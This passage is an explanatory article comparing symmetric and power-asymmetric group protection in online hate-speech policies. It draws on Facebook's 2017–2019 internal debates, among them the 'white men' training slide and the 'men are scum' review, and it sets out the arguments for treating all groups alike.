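# Symmetric and power-asymmetric protection of groups in hate-speech policies

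## Two ways to decide whom a hate-speech rule protects

A hate-speech policy is the part of an online platform's rules that forbids attacks on people because of their race, sex, religion or a similar trait. Companies such as Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), YouTube and Reddit write their own policies and decide whom those policies cover. One approach protects every race, sex and religion equally, so moderators who remove "women are scum" also remove "men are scum". The other gives more protection to groups with a history of persecution or disadvantage, and leaves people freer to insult groups that have held power.

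In *What Is Hate Speech?*, Brown (2017) traces the term "hate speech" to American legal scholars of the late 1980s, including Mari Matsuda, who argued that the law gave victims of racist speech too little redress. Journalists and ordinary people then adopted the term and used it more loosely. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* therefore distinguishes a legal concept, which belongs to legislatures and courts, from an ordinary one, which belongs to social norms and includes much lawful speech. Platform policies mostly use the ordinary concept, so a company can remove a post that no court would punish. One of the study's opening questions is whether a Black person who calls a white person a "honky" has engaged in hate speech, so the term alone does not settle which groups a policy should cover.

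### The parts of a policy

A fully developed policy starts with a list of protected characteristics, the traits it forbids attacking people for. Meta's *Hateful conduct* lists ten: sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, religion, disability and serious illness. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* has a similar list that adds veterans and the victims of major violent events. Companies revise these lists often. The Future of Free Speech's *Scope Creep* (2023), a study of eight platforms, found that the average number of protected characteristics had more than doubled since 2010. Companies also remove entries. Tubefilter's *YouTube's removal of "gender identity" from hate speech rules* (2025) describes a quiet edit that deleted that term but kept "sex, gender, or sexual orientation".

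A policy that lists protected traits tends to treat groups equally, because everyone has a race and a sex. But hardly any policy is fully symmetric, because a few of the listed traits protect only some people. "Veteran status" presumably protects veterans but not civilians, and "serious disease" protects people who are ill but not those who are healthy.

Meta then lists the forbidden attacks in two tiers of severity, based on what the user has written. Tier 1 covers the worst attacks: comparisons to vermin or bacteria, claims that a group consists of murderers or paedophiles, hopes that its members will die, and slurs. Tier 2 covers calls for exclusion, insults about character or intelligence, and targeted cursing. A post breaks the rule only when it makes a forbidden attack on the basis of a protected characteristic. A user may call accountants stupid, since Meta protects an occupation only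 when the user mentions it together with a protected characteristic. Users may also attack a religion more freely than its followers, since the policy mainly concerns people and not ideas.

The exceptions allow some posts that would otherwise break the rule. Meta allows users to quote a slur to condemn it, to post satire, and to curse at a gender after a romantic break-up. YouTube may allow hate speech in educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work.

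A hate-speech rule has no effect on a post until someone finds the post. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Comparing Platform Hate Speech Policies* (2020) found that platforms' rules had largely converged in wording but not in enforcement. Large companies could afford to search for violations with classifiers, machine-learning software that sorts text into hateful and not hateful, while others waited for users to report a post and then had a person review it. In mid-2019, Facebook also began using software to delete posts before any person had looked at them, as the Washington Post journalists Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly reported in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (2020).

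### Symmetric policies, power-asymmetric policies and the swap test

A symmetric policy gives every group defined by a protected characteristic the same protection, whether it is a majority or a minority. A power-asymmetric policy gives more protection to groups that policymakers consider marginalized than to groups they consider dominant. A marginalized group, in this sense, is one that is or has been systematically disadvantaged in the society in question.

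People often express the power-asymmetric idea in boxing terms, saying that it is acceptable to "punch up" by attacking or mocking a group with more power than one's own, but not to "punch down" by doing the same to a group with less. In *punching up/down*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Zimmer (2022) found the earliest figurative use in a 2006 newspaper profile of Keith Olbermann, a cable-news host with tiny ratings who liked to attack a far more popular rival. The phrase reached comedy in late 2010, during a row over the British comedian Frankie Boyle, when the comedian Richard Herring wrote that "punching downwards is just bullying". The psychologist Michael Inzlicht (*In praise of punching down*) complains that the norm has since become "sacrosanct in academic spaces" and argues for treating everyone's ideas alike, whatever their status.

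The metaphor of punching up or down fits moderation badly in one respect, because the direction depends on where both people stand, and a moderator usually knows the target of a post much better than its author. The live-streaming site Twitch, in *Introducing Our New Hateful Conduct & Harassment Policy* (2020), refused to put itself in the position of determining any user's identity. Moderators applying a power-asymmetric rule on a large platform will therefore tend to consider only the target. If the rule leaves men unprotected, a man who posts "men are trash" gets the same treatment as a woman who does.

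The swap test is a quick way to tell the two kinds of policy apart. A reader replaces the group in a statement with another group, keeps every other word, and checks whether the verdict changes. YouTube's published examples leave a blank for the group, as in "[Person with protected group status] is scum of the earth." The post breaks the rule whether the target is a man, a woman, a Muslim or a Christian, so the wording is symmetric.

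A policy's verdict can change when the groups are swapped without the policy favouring the marginalized. Meta forbids users from calling people mentally ill on the basis of religion but allows it on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. It fails the swap test because it would remove "Catholics are mentally ill" but leave up "trans people are mentally ill", which gives less protection to a small minority.

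Another problem with the test is that swapping the group can change what a sentence means, even when the other words stay the same. Meta lists the comparison of Black people to farm equipment as a stereotype historically linked to intimidation or violence. The same comparison applied to white people is still an insult, but it lacks that history. Supporters of symmetry will say that a rule has to work on words, because moderators can see them. Supporters of weighting by power will answer that the two sentences were never equivalent, so equal verdicts are no evidence of fairness.

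### Four places where power can enter

A company can take power into account when it decides whom the rule covers (scope), how bad an attack must be before moderators act (threshold), which otherwise forbidden posts to allow (exceptions), and which violations staff and software pursue first (enforcement priority). These choices are largely independent, so a policy can be symmetric in scope but asymmetric in enforcement. This is one reason people describe the same company's rules in opposite ways.

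The bluntest way to protect groups asymmetrically is to exclude some of them from the rule. For a few days in mid-2020, Reddit's rule expressly left out groups "in the majority". Some Twitter users had wanted a similar exception when the company asked the public about a ban on dehumanizing language. They said they should remain free to use it about hate groups and "other non-marginalized groups", according to Twitter's *Updating our rules against hateful conduct*.

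A company's stated reason for a hate-speech rule is a poor guide to which groups the rule protects. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US corporate human rights index* (2025) quotes the policy of X (formerly Twitter), which expresses particular concern for the "historically marginalized" but forbids abuse of anyone on the basis of a protected category. Twitch justified its 2020 rules by citing the harassment that women, LGBTQIA+ people and people of color suffer, but the rules listed race, sex and the other traits in neutral terms. Both companies' rules are therefore symmetric in scope.

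Threshold is subtler, because every group stays on the list and only the degree of protection varies. Meta's policy partly follows the power-asymmetric idea here and partly runs against it. The policy defines harmful stereotypes as dehumanizing comparisons that people have historically used against specific groups, such as Blackface, Holocaust denial and references to Dalits (the lowest group in the Hindu caste order) as menial laborers. Such content falls in Tier 1 because of what others have done to the target group in the past. But the policy protects immigrants and refugees only from Tier 1 attacks, so moderators were to remove "Christian men are totally useless" and allow "Mexican immigrants are trash!", according to training material published in The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025). Many people would call Mexican immigrants the more vulnerable of the two groups in the United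 States, so this threshold runs against the power-asymmetric idea.

Of the exceptions, the one for reclaimed slurs bears most directly on power. These are words that members of a group have taken back from the people who used them as insults. TikTok (2020) described them as "terms of empowerment" for the communities concerned and said it was training moderators to recognise them. The exception is difficult to apply because it seems to depend on who is speaking. Twitch declined to judge identity, so it allowed everyone to use certain terms but still banned using them in an explicitly hateful or targeted way. It admitted that this was "not a perfect solution". A company can also remove the exception. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* standard for advertisers forbids slurs in every context, including those that the general rule allows. The break-up exception, by contrast, makes no reference to power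 and covers a man cursing women as well as a woman cursing men.

Under ranked enforcement, one written rule covers all groups, but the company finds and removes some attacks before others. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that in 2020 Facebook stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans but still classed them as hate speech. By Facebook's own figures, its software was by then detecting 95 percent of the comments that the company judged to be hate speech, so a post that the software does not flag has a good chance of staying up.

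### Four posts under three rules

The differences are easiest to see in the short, crude posts that moderators routinely handle. The table assumes that the platform is in the United States, that its list of forbidden attacks includes words like "trash", "stupid" and "disgusting", as Facebook's did in 2020, and that no exception applies to the post. In the middle column, "majority" means the socially dominant group. The last column follows the system Facebook introduced in 2020.

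| Post | Symmetric rule | Rule that leaves out majorities | Symmetric rule with ranked enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Men are trash" | Comes down | Stays up | Breaks the rule, but stays up until someone reports it |
| "Women are trash" | Comes down | Comes down | Probably comes down automatically |
| "White people are stupid" | Comes down | Stays up | Breaks the rule, but stays up until someone reports it |
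| "Gay people are disgusting" | Comes down | Comes down | Comes down automatically, with high priority |

Facebook's earlier practice was symmetric. For *Men Are Scum*, Van Zuylen-Wood (2019) sat in on a company meeting about that phrase and found that Facebook also banned "men are trash" and "men are pigs." According to Dwoskin and colleagues, it treated "White people are stupid" the same as an antisemitic slur.

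The middle column depends heavily on what "majority" means. The Stanford Internet Observatory pointed out that women outnumber men in most countries. If moderators defined the majority by population, the entries in the first two rows would swap, and the rule would protect men from women.

In the last column, the platform still removes the posts about men and white people if a user reports them. The Australian trade magazine B&T made the same point about "Men are Dumb" in *How Will Facebook's New Algorithm Police Hate Speech?*. Ranked enforcement and a rule that leaves out majorities therefore give the same result for a post that nobody reports. They differ when someone complains, because a man who reports "men are trash" can appeal to the written rule only under ranked enforcement.

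The entry for "women are trash" is less certain than the rest. Women were not among the groups that Facebook moved down its list in 2020, so automatic removal presumably continued for them. But the entertainment site Pajiba, quoting a later Washington Post story, described a proposal, rejected by Facebook's leadership, under which software would not have deleted comments against women or Mexicans either. That proposal would have treated the post about women the same as the post about men. Anyone who ranks groups has to place every group somewhere, and it is not obvious where women belong.

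Meta has since changed the results without ranking any groups, by changing which insults its policy lists. The current policy still forbids allegations of stupidity, which covers "white people are stupid". The company has deleted "disgusting" from its examples of forbidden attacks, although the policy's introduction still promises to remove "expressions of contempt or disgust". A moderator who follows the detailed list now has stronger grounds for removing the post about white people than the post about gay people, even though the policy protects both groups on the same terms.

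### Objections to both designs

Some people would leave all four posts up. Brown names C. Edwin Baker, Ronald Dworkin, Robert Post, Nadine Strossen and Eric Heinze among the critics of hate-speech regulation in general. In his summary, they argue that such regulation harms autonomy and self-realization, does not work and often backfires, and damages democracy and the legitimacy of government. These arguments mostly concern law, where the state imposes the penalty, and they apply only partly to a private company's rules.

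Some critics object to restricting hate speech at all, which is a separate dispute from whether a policy should be symmetric or power-asymmetric. If a power-asymmetric policy removes "women are trash" and leaves up "men are trash", these critics object only to the removal. Evidence that bans backfire would count against both kinds of policy. It would help to choose between them only if it showed that one backfires more than the other.

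The Future of Free Speech applies the general criticism to platforms and offers two remedies. Companies could limit their bans to those that fit the standards of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that protects free expression and requires states to prohibit certain incitement to hatred. Or they could let outside groups build filters, and users would choose among them by their values and tolerance. The filters would take the decision away from the platform, but whoever built one for hate speech would still have to decide whether it should hide "men are trash" along with "women are trash".

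## Facebook's equal rule and the "white men" training slide

Facebook's equal treatment of groups first drew wide attention on 28 June 2017, when the investigative newsroom ProPublica described leaked documents written to train Facebook's content reviewers, who decide whether reported posts stay up. Facebook did not publish its full rule book until April 2018. One training slide listed "female drivers", "black children" and "white men", and trainees had to say which of the three Facebook protected from hate speech. The correct answer was "white men", according to *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017).

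The slide illustrated "white men" with a photograph of the Backstreet Boys, a pop group (Fortune, 2017). According to Techdirt's *Facebook 'Hate Speech' Rules Protect Races And Sexes*, the image went viral without the explanation behind it. Although Facebook's rules had a serious flaw, they did not rank white people above black people. People who saw only the image could reasonably have concluded otherwise.

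### How Facebook combined two traits

Facebook's 2017 list of protected traits was much the same as Meta's current list, but did not include caste. Its list of unprotected traits, which Techdirt reproduced, included age, occupation, social class, appearance and political ideology.

Many posts describe their target by two traits, so reviewers needed a rule for combinations. Facebook protected such a group only if both traits were on its protected list. If only one was, Facebook treated the group as a "subset" and let users attack it much more freely. Mic's *Facebook moderators are trained to protect "white men" and not "black children"* gives "teen girls" as another unprotected subset. The Week's *Facebook teaches its censors to protect 'white men' from hate speech* contrasts "Irish women", whom Facebook protected, with "Irish teens", whom it did not.

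Facebook protected "white men" because race and sex were both on its list of protected traits. It did not protect "black children" because age was not on the list. The rule applied the same way whichever race was named, so Facebook protected black men but not white children. "Old white men" would also have been unprotected, because the phrase adds age.

The wording of the 2017 rule therefore passes the swap test for race, but a neutral rule can still hurt one group more than another. If users attacked black children more often than white children, the gap in the rule exposed black children to more abuse. ProPublica gave no counts that would show whether this happened.

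A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that Facebook left subsets unprotected because groups such as female drivers had not seemed especially sensitive, and because the company's default was to allow speech. According to van Zuylen-Wood, staff also assumed that anyone who threatened a target as specific as "Latina actresses" was exaggerating, joking or annoyed about a bad film. That assumption is reasonable for actresses but much less so for children. Leaving subsets unprotected also meant that anyone who wanted to abuse a race or a religion could easily get round the rule by adding a word to the group's name.

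Migrants already had the partial protection they have under Meta's present policy. Facebook had made them a "quasi-protected" group after Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe. Users could demand their exclusion or call them "filthy", but not "filth".

### The Delgado and Higgins posts

Angwin and Grassegger opened their article with two posts that Facebook had treated differently. After a terrorist attack in London in June 2017, Clay Higgins, a Republican congressman from Louisiana, wrote of "radicalized" Muslims, "Hunt them, identify them, and kill them." Reviewers left the post up. A month earlier, Didi Delgado, a Boston poet and Black Lives Matter activist, had written "All white people are racist." Facebook removed her post and disabled her account for seven days.

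The subset rule explains the contrast. Being radicalized was not a protected trait, so Higgins had attacked a subset of Muslims, while Delgado had written about white people as a whole. When the target was a subset, reviewers could give little weight to severity, even though most people would think a call to kill worse than an accusation of racism. Donald Trump may have benefited from the same rule in late 2015, when he called on Facebook for a stop to Muslims entering the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, let the post stand as part of political discourse. One person close to the company's decision-making told ProPublica that the post could also be read as an attack on Muslim immigrants, a subset.

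The two posts call for different remedies. If Facebook had protected subsets, it would have removed Higgins's post, but it would still have removed Delgado's, because "white people" means a whole race, not a subset. To keep her post up, Facebook would have had to protect white people less than other races, or allow accusations of that kind against everyone.

Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, objected to the equal treatment itself. She told ProPublica that the rules were "incorporating this color-blindness idea", which she thought contrary to the spirit of equal protection in law. American law at the time permitted some preferences for women and racial minorities to redress discrimination, but Facebook's rules had no equivalent. She said the approach would "protect the people who least need it" and take protection away from those who did need it. Her objection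 would have applied even if Facebook had covered black children from the start, since white men would still have had as much protection as black men.

Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, replied that the company had to apply one standard worldwide. She said its policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes" because people in different places disagree about what is acceptable to share. National rules would also disrupt conversations, since friends on Facebook often live in different countries and a post hidden in only one country would be missing for some of them.

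Bickert explained why Facebook wanted a single rule, but a single rule can still protect some groups more than others, for example by protecting women more than men everywhere. Her argument is stronger for religions and ethnic groups, which may be a majority in one country and a minority in another.

### The October 2017 rewrite

After the ProPublica article, Bickert decided to rewrite the hate-speech policy. Two of her staff, David Caragliano and Gaurav Upot, spent four months on a first revision, with advice from seven departments and more than 30 academics, NGOs and activist groups. According to van Zuylen-Wood, the revision they finished in October 2017 divided attacks into three tiers of severity. The first tier contained calls for violence, dehumanizing words such as "scum", and offensive visual stereotypes, such as a picture of a Jewish person as a rat. The second contained statements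 of inferiority, and the third contained calls for exclusion. Slurs had a separate category and were judged by context, partly because Facebook had been deleting the word "dyke" when LGBTQ people used it themselves.

Black children gained protection because the revision also changed how Facebook treated subsets. An unprotected second trait no longer cancelled a protected one, so Facebook now protected groups such as "Catholic theologians" and "black children". The tiers alone could not have helped black children, because they rank what users say, not whom they say it about.

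The exact timing is less clear. ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, published at the end of 2017, says Facebook responded to the June article with a simpler change, adding age to its protected traits. This protected black children, since race and age now both counted. But ProPublica reported that subsets in general were still unprotected, so users could attack "poor children" or Indian taxi drivers. Facebook may have finished the wider revision in October and put it into force later. In both accounts, black children had gained protection by the end of the year.

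The table applies the two repairs to the groups discussed so far. It assumes that under the full revision one protected trait was enough.

| Group | Traits | June 2017 rule | With age added | With subsets covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race, sex | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Black men | Race, sex | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| White children | Race, age | Unprotected | Protected | Protected |
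| Black children | Race, age | Unprotected | Protected | Protected |
| Female drivers | Sex, driving | Unprotected | Unprotected | Protected |
| Radicalized Muslims | Religion, radicalization | Unprotected | Unprotected | Protected |

In every column, the white group and the matching black group get the same verdict. Facebook had fixed the flaw in how it handled combinations but had not addressed Citron's complaint.

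Higgins's post had done the most to expose the gap in the old rules. Van Zuylen-Wood found that it would have broken the new ones, but that Facebook still kept it up under an exemption for newsworthy content. Bickert defended the decision by saying that people should be able to discuss what a politician says.

Facebook also explained the change badly. At a Senate hearing in September 2018, Senator Kamala Harris asked Sheryl Sandberg, the company's chief operating officer, about the training materials and black children. Sandberg called it "a bad policy that was changed", according to Slate (2018), and added that the rule had been about children rather than black children in particular. She described the rule's logic correctly but could not tell Harris when the company had changed the policy.

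The tiers also affected enforcement. Engineers trained Facebook's classifier to detect only the most severe tier, which included the word "scum". Facebook went from flagging about a quarter of hate speech before any user did to flagging more than half.

### The review of "men are scum"

In the autumn of 2017, early in the #MeToo movement, the comedy writer Nicole Silverberg published a list of ways men needed to do better, then shared on Facebook the abuse she received for it. When another comedian, Marcia Belsky, commented "Men are scum" under the post, Facebook banned her for 30 days. Belsky raised the ban in a Facebook group of about 500 female comics, some of whom had received similar bans. On 24 November, dozens of "men are scum" posts went up in protest, and Facebook took them down.

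A Facebook spokesperson defended the company's rule, telling The Daily Beast that the phrase was a threat and hate speech toward a protected group, and that Facebook protected all genders, races and religions (Uproxx, *Facebook Has Been Banning Women For Calling Men Who Troll Them ‘Scum’*). Nurik (2019) interviewed 13 people, mostly women from the protest and their contacts, and argued that Facebook enforced its rules unequally between men and women.

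Zuckerberg made it known inside the company that the policy concerned him too. In the autumn of 2018, Bickert's team discussed the phrase at one of its fortnightly meetings, which van Zuylen-Wood attended. Mary deBree, who introduced the subject, said that Facebook did not want to silence people who were raising awareness of sexual assault, but that allowing more attacks based on gender might also lead to more misogyny.

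She and Caragliano proposed several fixes. One was to punish attacks on gender less harshly than attacks on race. This would still treat the sexes alike, since both "men are scum" and "women are scum" would stay up. Another, power-asymmetric option was to protect women from all hate speech but men only from explicit calls for violence. Caragliano showed a graph of internal research which found that attacks on women upset users more than attacks on men did.

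This finding gives the asymmetric option limited support, because Van Zuylen-Wood does not report how large the difference was or how Facebook measured it. Being upset is also only one kind of harm. A company that based its rules on how upset users were would protect the groups that users most disliked seeing abused, and those might not be the groups with the least power.

Bickert's instinct was to treat all genders the same. She suspected that women and people of other genders received more attacks than men, but she thought a policy based on that difference would end up applying to everybody except men.

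Four working groups then spent about four months on the problem and studied 6,800 examples of gendered hate speech from the platform. DeBree said that a case for allowing "men are disgusting" was easy to make. She was uncomfortable, though, with letting users write the same thing about gay men or Chinese men.

These examples bring back the problem of combined traits. If Facebook stopped protecting men, it would have to decide whether to protect groups that combined "men" with a protected trait. "Gay men" would become a subset and lose protection under the logic of the old training slide, but the word "gay" would be enough to keep them protected under the logic of the revision. So Facebook already had a way to handle deBree's two examples. But "white" is a protected trait too, so reviewers would have had to remove "white men are disgusting" while leaving up "men are disgusting". To avoid that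 result, Facebook would have needed to rank races as well as sexes. It is hard to remove protection from men alone without weighing power across much of the list of protected traits.

The minutes of the team's decision meeting on 29 January 2019 record further difficulties (Facebook, 2019). One option was to give gender the same partial protection as migrants, so that reviewers would remove only Tier 1 attacks. But in the posts staff had examined, men received more of the Tier 1 attacks, while women more often received Tier 2 and 3 attacks. The option would therefore have removed more attacks on men than on women, the opposite of what Facebook's critics wanted. It would also have left up insults and calls for exclusion aimed at trans and non-binary people. Staff had tried to limit the proposal to speech about "men" and "women", but found that reviewers could not always tell attacks on trans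 people from other attacks on gender.

The same imbalance matters for the policy Facebook already had. If men receive more of the Tier 1 attacks and software looks mainly for Tier 1, it will tend to catch a larger share of attacks on men than of attacks on women, even though the written rule forbids both. Staff at the meeting recognised this and stressed the need for automatic detection beyond the top tier.

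Outside experts disagreed on a remedy. Some wanted more protection for women than for men, and others wanted less protection for everyone. Many women's groups preferred to keep the existing rule because they feared that special protection for women would provoke a backlash. The strongest critics of Facebook's removal of "men are trash" wanted it to treat speech about men and women separately, but staff reported that many of them objected more to inconsistent enforcement than to the rule itself.

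Facebook decided to change nothing. Van Zuylen-Wood writes that almost everyone on Bickert's team favoured, in the abstract, a policy that accounted for power imbalances, but that it proved impossible to apply to more than two billion users. He was well placed to judge because he had spent months embedded with the team, as Facebook's *What Kind of Society Is it Going to Be?* confirms, though he was reporting an impression and not a vote. If he is right, Facebook kept the equal rule mainly because its staff could not find an unequal one that worked, so the decision tells us little about whether they thought abuse of men was as serious as abuse of women.

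Facebook made one small concession that month, an exception for break-ups. The statement "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" became acceptable, according to a passage that the programmer Willison (2019) quoted on his blog.

### Zuckerberg's defence and later changes

In July 2019 a Facebook employee asked Zuckerberg why "men are trash" counted as Tier 1 hate speech, which meant that software could delete most posts containing it. *Why you can't say 'men are trash' on Facebook* (Newton, 2019) published Zuckerberg's answer from leaked audio. He said that gender is a protected category and suggested imagining the sentence as "Muslims are trash" instead. He rejected a separate policy for historically oppressed groups, saying that Facebook should not be "in the business of assessing which group has been disadvantaged". Majorities and minorities differ from country to country,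 and about 30,000 people had to apply the rules consistently in more than 150 languages.

The swap is the weaker part of this answer, because replacing a sex with a religion works only if Facebook should treat all protected traits alike, which was the point in dispute. Someone can want "Muslims are trash" removed and "men are trash" left up without contradiction. The argument about consistent enforcement does not have this weakness, but it depends on what reviewers and software can do at a given time, as Zuckerberg conceded when he said that Facebook did not have the technology "yet". A year later the company tried ranked enforcement, a technical solution it called Project WoW.

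Facebook had meanwhile started to bring history into its written policy in another way. Facebook's *Product Policy Forum* (2019) contains slides from a May 2019 policy meeting where staff discussed how to distinguish generalizations about a group from statements about what its members do. The rules then had reviewers remove "Men are rapists" and allow "This man raped me", while "Men are raping people all over America" was a grey area. Staff recommended removing statements that attributed violent crimes to a group, unless the user limited the claim to some members, described personal experience or referred to real events.

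In their examples, Facebook would remove "Muslim migrants are raping women in the streets" but keep a post about white men killing people in elementary schools and synagogues. The proposed test did not mention race or religion, so the difference presumably came from the second post's allusion to real shootings. But staff also noted that historical and social context mattered for certain attacks, and they planned a separate policy on hateful stereotypes. Meta's current rule on harmful stereotypes fits that plan.

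The equal rule on gender was still in force in 2023. In *Violence against women* (2023), the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, overturned the removal of two Instagram posts by a user in Sweden. One included the sentence "men murder, rape and abuse women mentally and physically". Meta had already restored that post after the Board selected the case. In the other, a woman called herself a man-hater but said that she did not hate all men. The majority read each post as a whole and concluded that it condemned violent men, not men in general. Some members thought that the worldwide pattern of violence against women should inform the reading of the first post. Others said that power differentials should not affect its interpretation, and the majority did not rely on them.

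The Board's approach can protect speech about male violence without favoring either sex, but only if the reviewer has the context. The context for Belsky's comment was in Silverberg's post, directly above it. A reviewer who saw only "Men are scum" would have missed that context.

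## The case for protecting every group alike

Facebook kept its equal rule for largely practical reasons. Supporters of symmetry make the stronger claim that a company should protect every group alike even if its moderators could apply a rule weighted by power.

Other large platforms word their rules similarly. YouTube, X and Twitch all name traits such as race and sex rather than particular races or sexes. *What's caught in the wide net cast by hate speech policies?*, from the American free-speech organization FIRE, quotes Facebook's 2017 definition, which covered anything that "directly attacks people based on" a protected characteristic. A power-asymmetric rule would need a narrower term than "people", such as "members of marginalized groups".

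### Equal worth and individual judgment

The moral argument for symmetry is that people are equal in worth, so contempt for someone's race or sex is wrong whichever race or sex it is. *Racism Revised*, in the conservative Claremont Review of Books, appeals to Martin Luther King Jr., who in 1967 called racism "the arrogant assertion that one race is the center of value". By that standard, it is racist to say the world could get by without white people. Many academics now prefer to define racism as prejudice plus power, which *Racism Revised* traces to the psychologist Patricia Bidol-Padva in 1970. Under this definition, an insult to a dominant group may be prejudiced but cannot be racist. The American Conservative's *Candace Owens* (2018) objects that the moral meaning of an act then depends on "who is doing it to whom".

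Equal worth supports a symmetric policy only if hate speech is wrong mainly because of the contempt it expresses. In that case, the same contempt is equally wrong whoever the target is. Someone who thinks hate speech is wrong because of the harm it does can believe in equal worth and still want more protection for the groups it harms most, just as a doctor can value all her patients equally and still treat the sickest first. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether contempt or harm makes hate speech wrong.

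Another argument is that people should be judged as individuals. Andrew Sullivan, then a columnist at New York magazine, associated racism with a "willingness to pre-judge people by the color of their skin", in a column that Popula (2018) quoted. Anyone who posts "white people are stupid" judges millions of strangers. Critics of power-asymmetric policies say that moderators who apply them make a similar mistake when they infer from a person's race or sex how much protection that person needs.

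The critics often point to poor white people. The Claremont Review of Books contrasts a nonwhite, Harvard-trained lawyer on a national newspaper's editorial board with an unemployed white factory worker in the Rust Belt. The World Socialist Web Site (2018) made the same point from the left, asking where white teachers and Amazon workers could line up for their share of the power structure's benefits. Quillette's *A Closer Look at Anti-White Rhetoric* (2018) cites the writer William Deresiewicz's estimate that lower-income whites make up about 40 percent of Americans but at most a few percent of students at elite colleges.

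These examples show that race is an unreliable guide to one person's power, but it could still be a fair guide to a group's average power. A symmetric policy doesn't account for individual circumstances either. It protects the newspaper editor and the factory worker equally, regardless of which of them needs it.

### Predictability for users and moderators

If a platform with a symmetric rule removes "women are trash", users can expect it to remove "men are trash" too. Under a power-asymmetric rule, they would also need to know how the company ranks the two groups by power, which may depend on the country.

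A symmetric rule would give moderators one less thing to decide, and they have very little time. In Quillette's *Facebook Has a Right to Block 'Hate Speech'*, Brian Amerige, a former Facebook engineer, describes about 8,000 contractors working from 1,400 pages of rules, spread over dozens of presentations and spreadsheets. They typically had eight to ten seconds for each post, and many used Google Translate to make sense of the rules. They probably could not also have judged which groups held power in the society a post came from.

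Amerige, however, thought the results were "barely better than random" and wanted Facebook to drop its hate-speech rules and keep only those against harassment, threats and incitement. If he is right about the error rate, users cannot predict much under a symmetric rule either. A company could also make a power-asymmetric rule fairly predictable by giving moderators a fixed list of protected groups. Predictability is therefore a good argument against asking moderators to weigh power case by case, but a weaker one against using such a list.

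### The danger of letting an authority rank groups

A fixed list gives great power to whoever writes it. Open Casebook's *Hate Speech* reprints a 2018 essay on this danger by Lee Rowland, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union. She compares two men who had studied at the University of Nevada, Reno. Peter Cytanovic became famous when he was photographed carrying a torch at the white-nationalist rally in Charlottesville. Colin Kaepernick, a football player, became famous for kneeling during the national anthem to protest police brutality. Rowland, a progressive, easily chose between their causes, but she asked readers to imagine the government deciding which man was too hateful to speak. President Trump had called marchers at Charlottesville "very fine people" and Black players who protested "sons of bitches".

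Rowland was arguing against hate-speech laws in general, but her point also applies to a company that already has a hate-speech rule. If the company claims the authority to rank groups, it will still have that authority after its owner or the political mood changes, and it may then rank groups in a way that the rule's first supporters would hate.

Symmetry limits this discretion but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to choose the protected characteristics. Amerige counted nine protected classes in American federal law, 12 in California, 10 in the United Kingdom, 11 in Facebook's public rules, and 17 in its internal ones. He called any such list "essentially arbitrary". Choosing traits still differs from choosing groups, because a company that adds religion to a symmetric list protects Christians and Muslims together, whatever its staff think of either.

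Antisemitism is a particular problem for anyone who ranks groups by power. In The Forward's *Can You Be Racist Against White People (Like Sarah Jeong)?*, Batya Ungar-Sargon, the Jewish newspaper's opinion editor, argues that antisemites hate Jews because they believe Jews secretly control the world. An antisemite can therefore present his attacks as attacks on the powerful. She adds that most Jews in 2018 did not lack institutional power, so a definition of racism that required its victims to be powerless would exclude them.

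Her objection works well against a policy that considers only present power, but less well against one that also considers history, since few groups have a longer record of persecution. A policymaker who considers both, however, must decide how much weight to give each when they conflict, a judgment that a symmetric rule avoids.

### Reciprocity

People may accept a restriction more readily if it also binds their opponents. Rowland illustrates this with two American cases. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction of Charles Brandenburg, who had held a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio, because his talk of violence posed no immediate and specific risk. Charles Evers, a leader of the civil-rights group NAACP, later faced a lawsuit for promising to "break the damn neck" of anyone who broke a boycott of racist white businesses. He relied on the Brandenburg precedent and won. Rowland admits that rights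 tend to reach the powerful first, but she thinks that is a reason to extend them.

A hate-speech policy imposes a shared prohibition, which can affect minorities differently from the shared freedom in the Evers case. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), the Supreme Court upheld a state law against publications that exposed citizens "of any race, color, creed or religion" to contempt. The defendant had distributed a leaflet urging Chicago's officials to halt the "encroachment" of Black people on white neighborhoods. Justice William O. Douglas dissented because he thought the law's symmetry made it dangerous to minorities. He warned that the next defendant might be a Black man who had denounced lynch law in heated terms. Facebook came close to what he feared when it suspended Didi Delgado for seven days for writing that all white people are racist.

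There is also a factual question of whether the public accepts equal rules more easily. Sullivan, quoted in Salon's *Andrew Sullivan plays himself*, predicted that excusing insults to white people would deepen "the kind of resentment that gave us Trump", but he offered no measurements. Facebook's consultations provide modest support, since many of the women's groups it asked feared a backlash against special protection.

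### Viewpoint neutrality and *R.A.V. v. St. Paul*

Supporters of symmetry also argue that a rule should not favor one side of a dispute, an argument with a well-known source in American law. If a woman and a man are quarreling online about feminism, a policy that lets her write "men are trash" but forbids him to answer "women are trash" restricts only him.

On 21 June 1990, several teenagers in St. Paul, Minnesota, allegedly taped broken chair legs into a cross and burned it inside a Black family's fenced yard. The city charged one of them, known in court as R.A.V., under an ordinance against displaying symbols that arouse "anger, alarm or resentment" on the basis of race, color, creed, religion or gender. Minnesota's courts read the ordinance as covering only "fighting words", insults that by themselves cause injury or tend to provoke immediate violence. American governments may ordinarily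 ban such words, but the United States Supreme Court struck the ordinance down in 1992.

In the main opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that even when a government may ban a whole class of speech, it may not ban only the part whose message it dislikes. A city can prohibit obscenity, for example, but not only the obscenity that criticizes the city government. St. Paul had banned fighting words about race or religion but allowed them about an opponent's politics, union membership or homosexuality.

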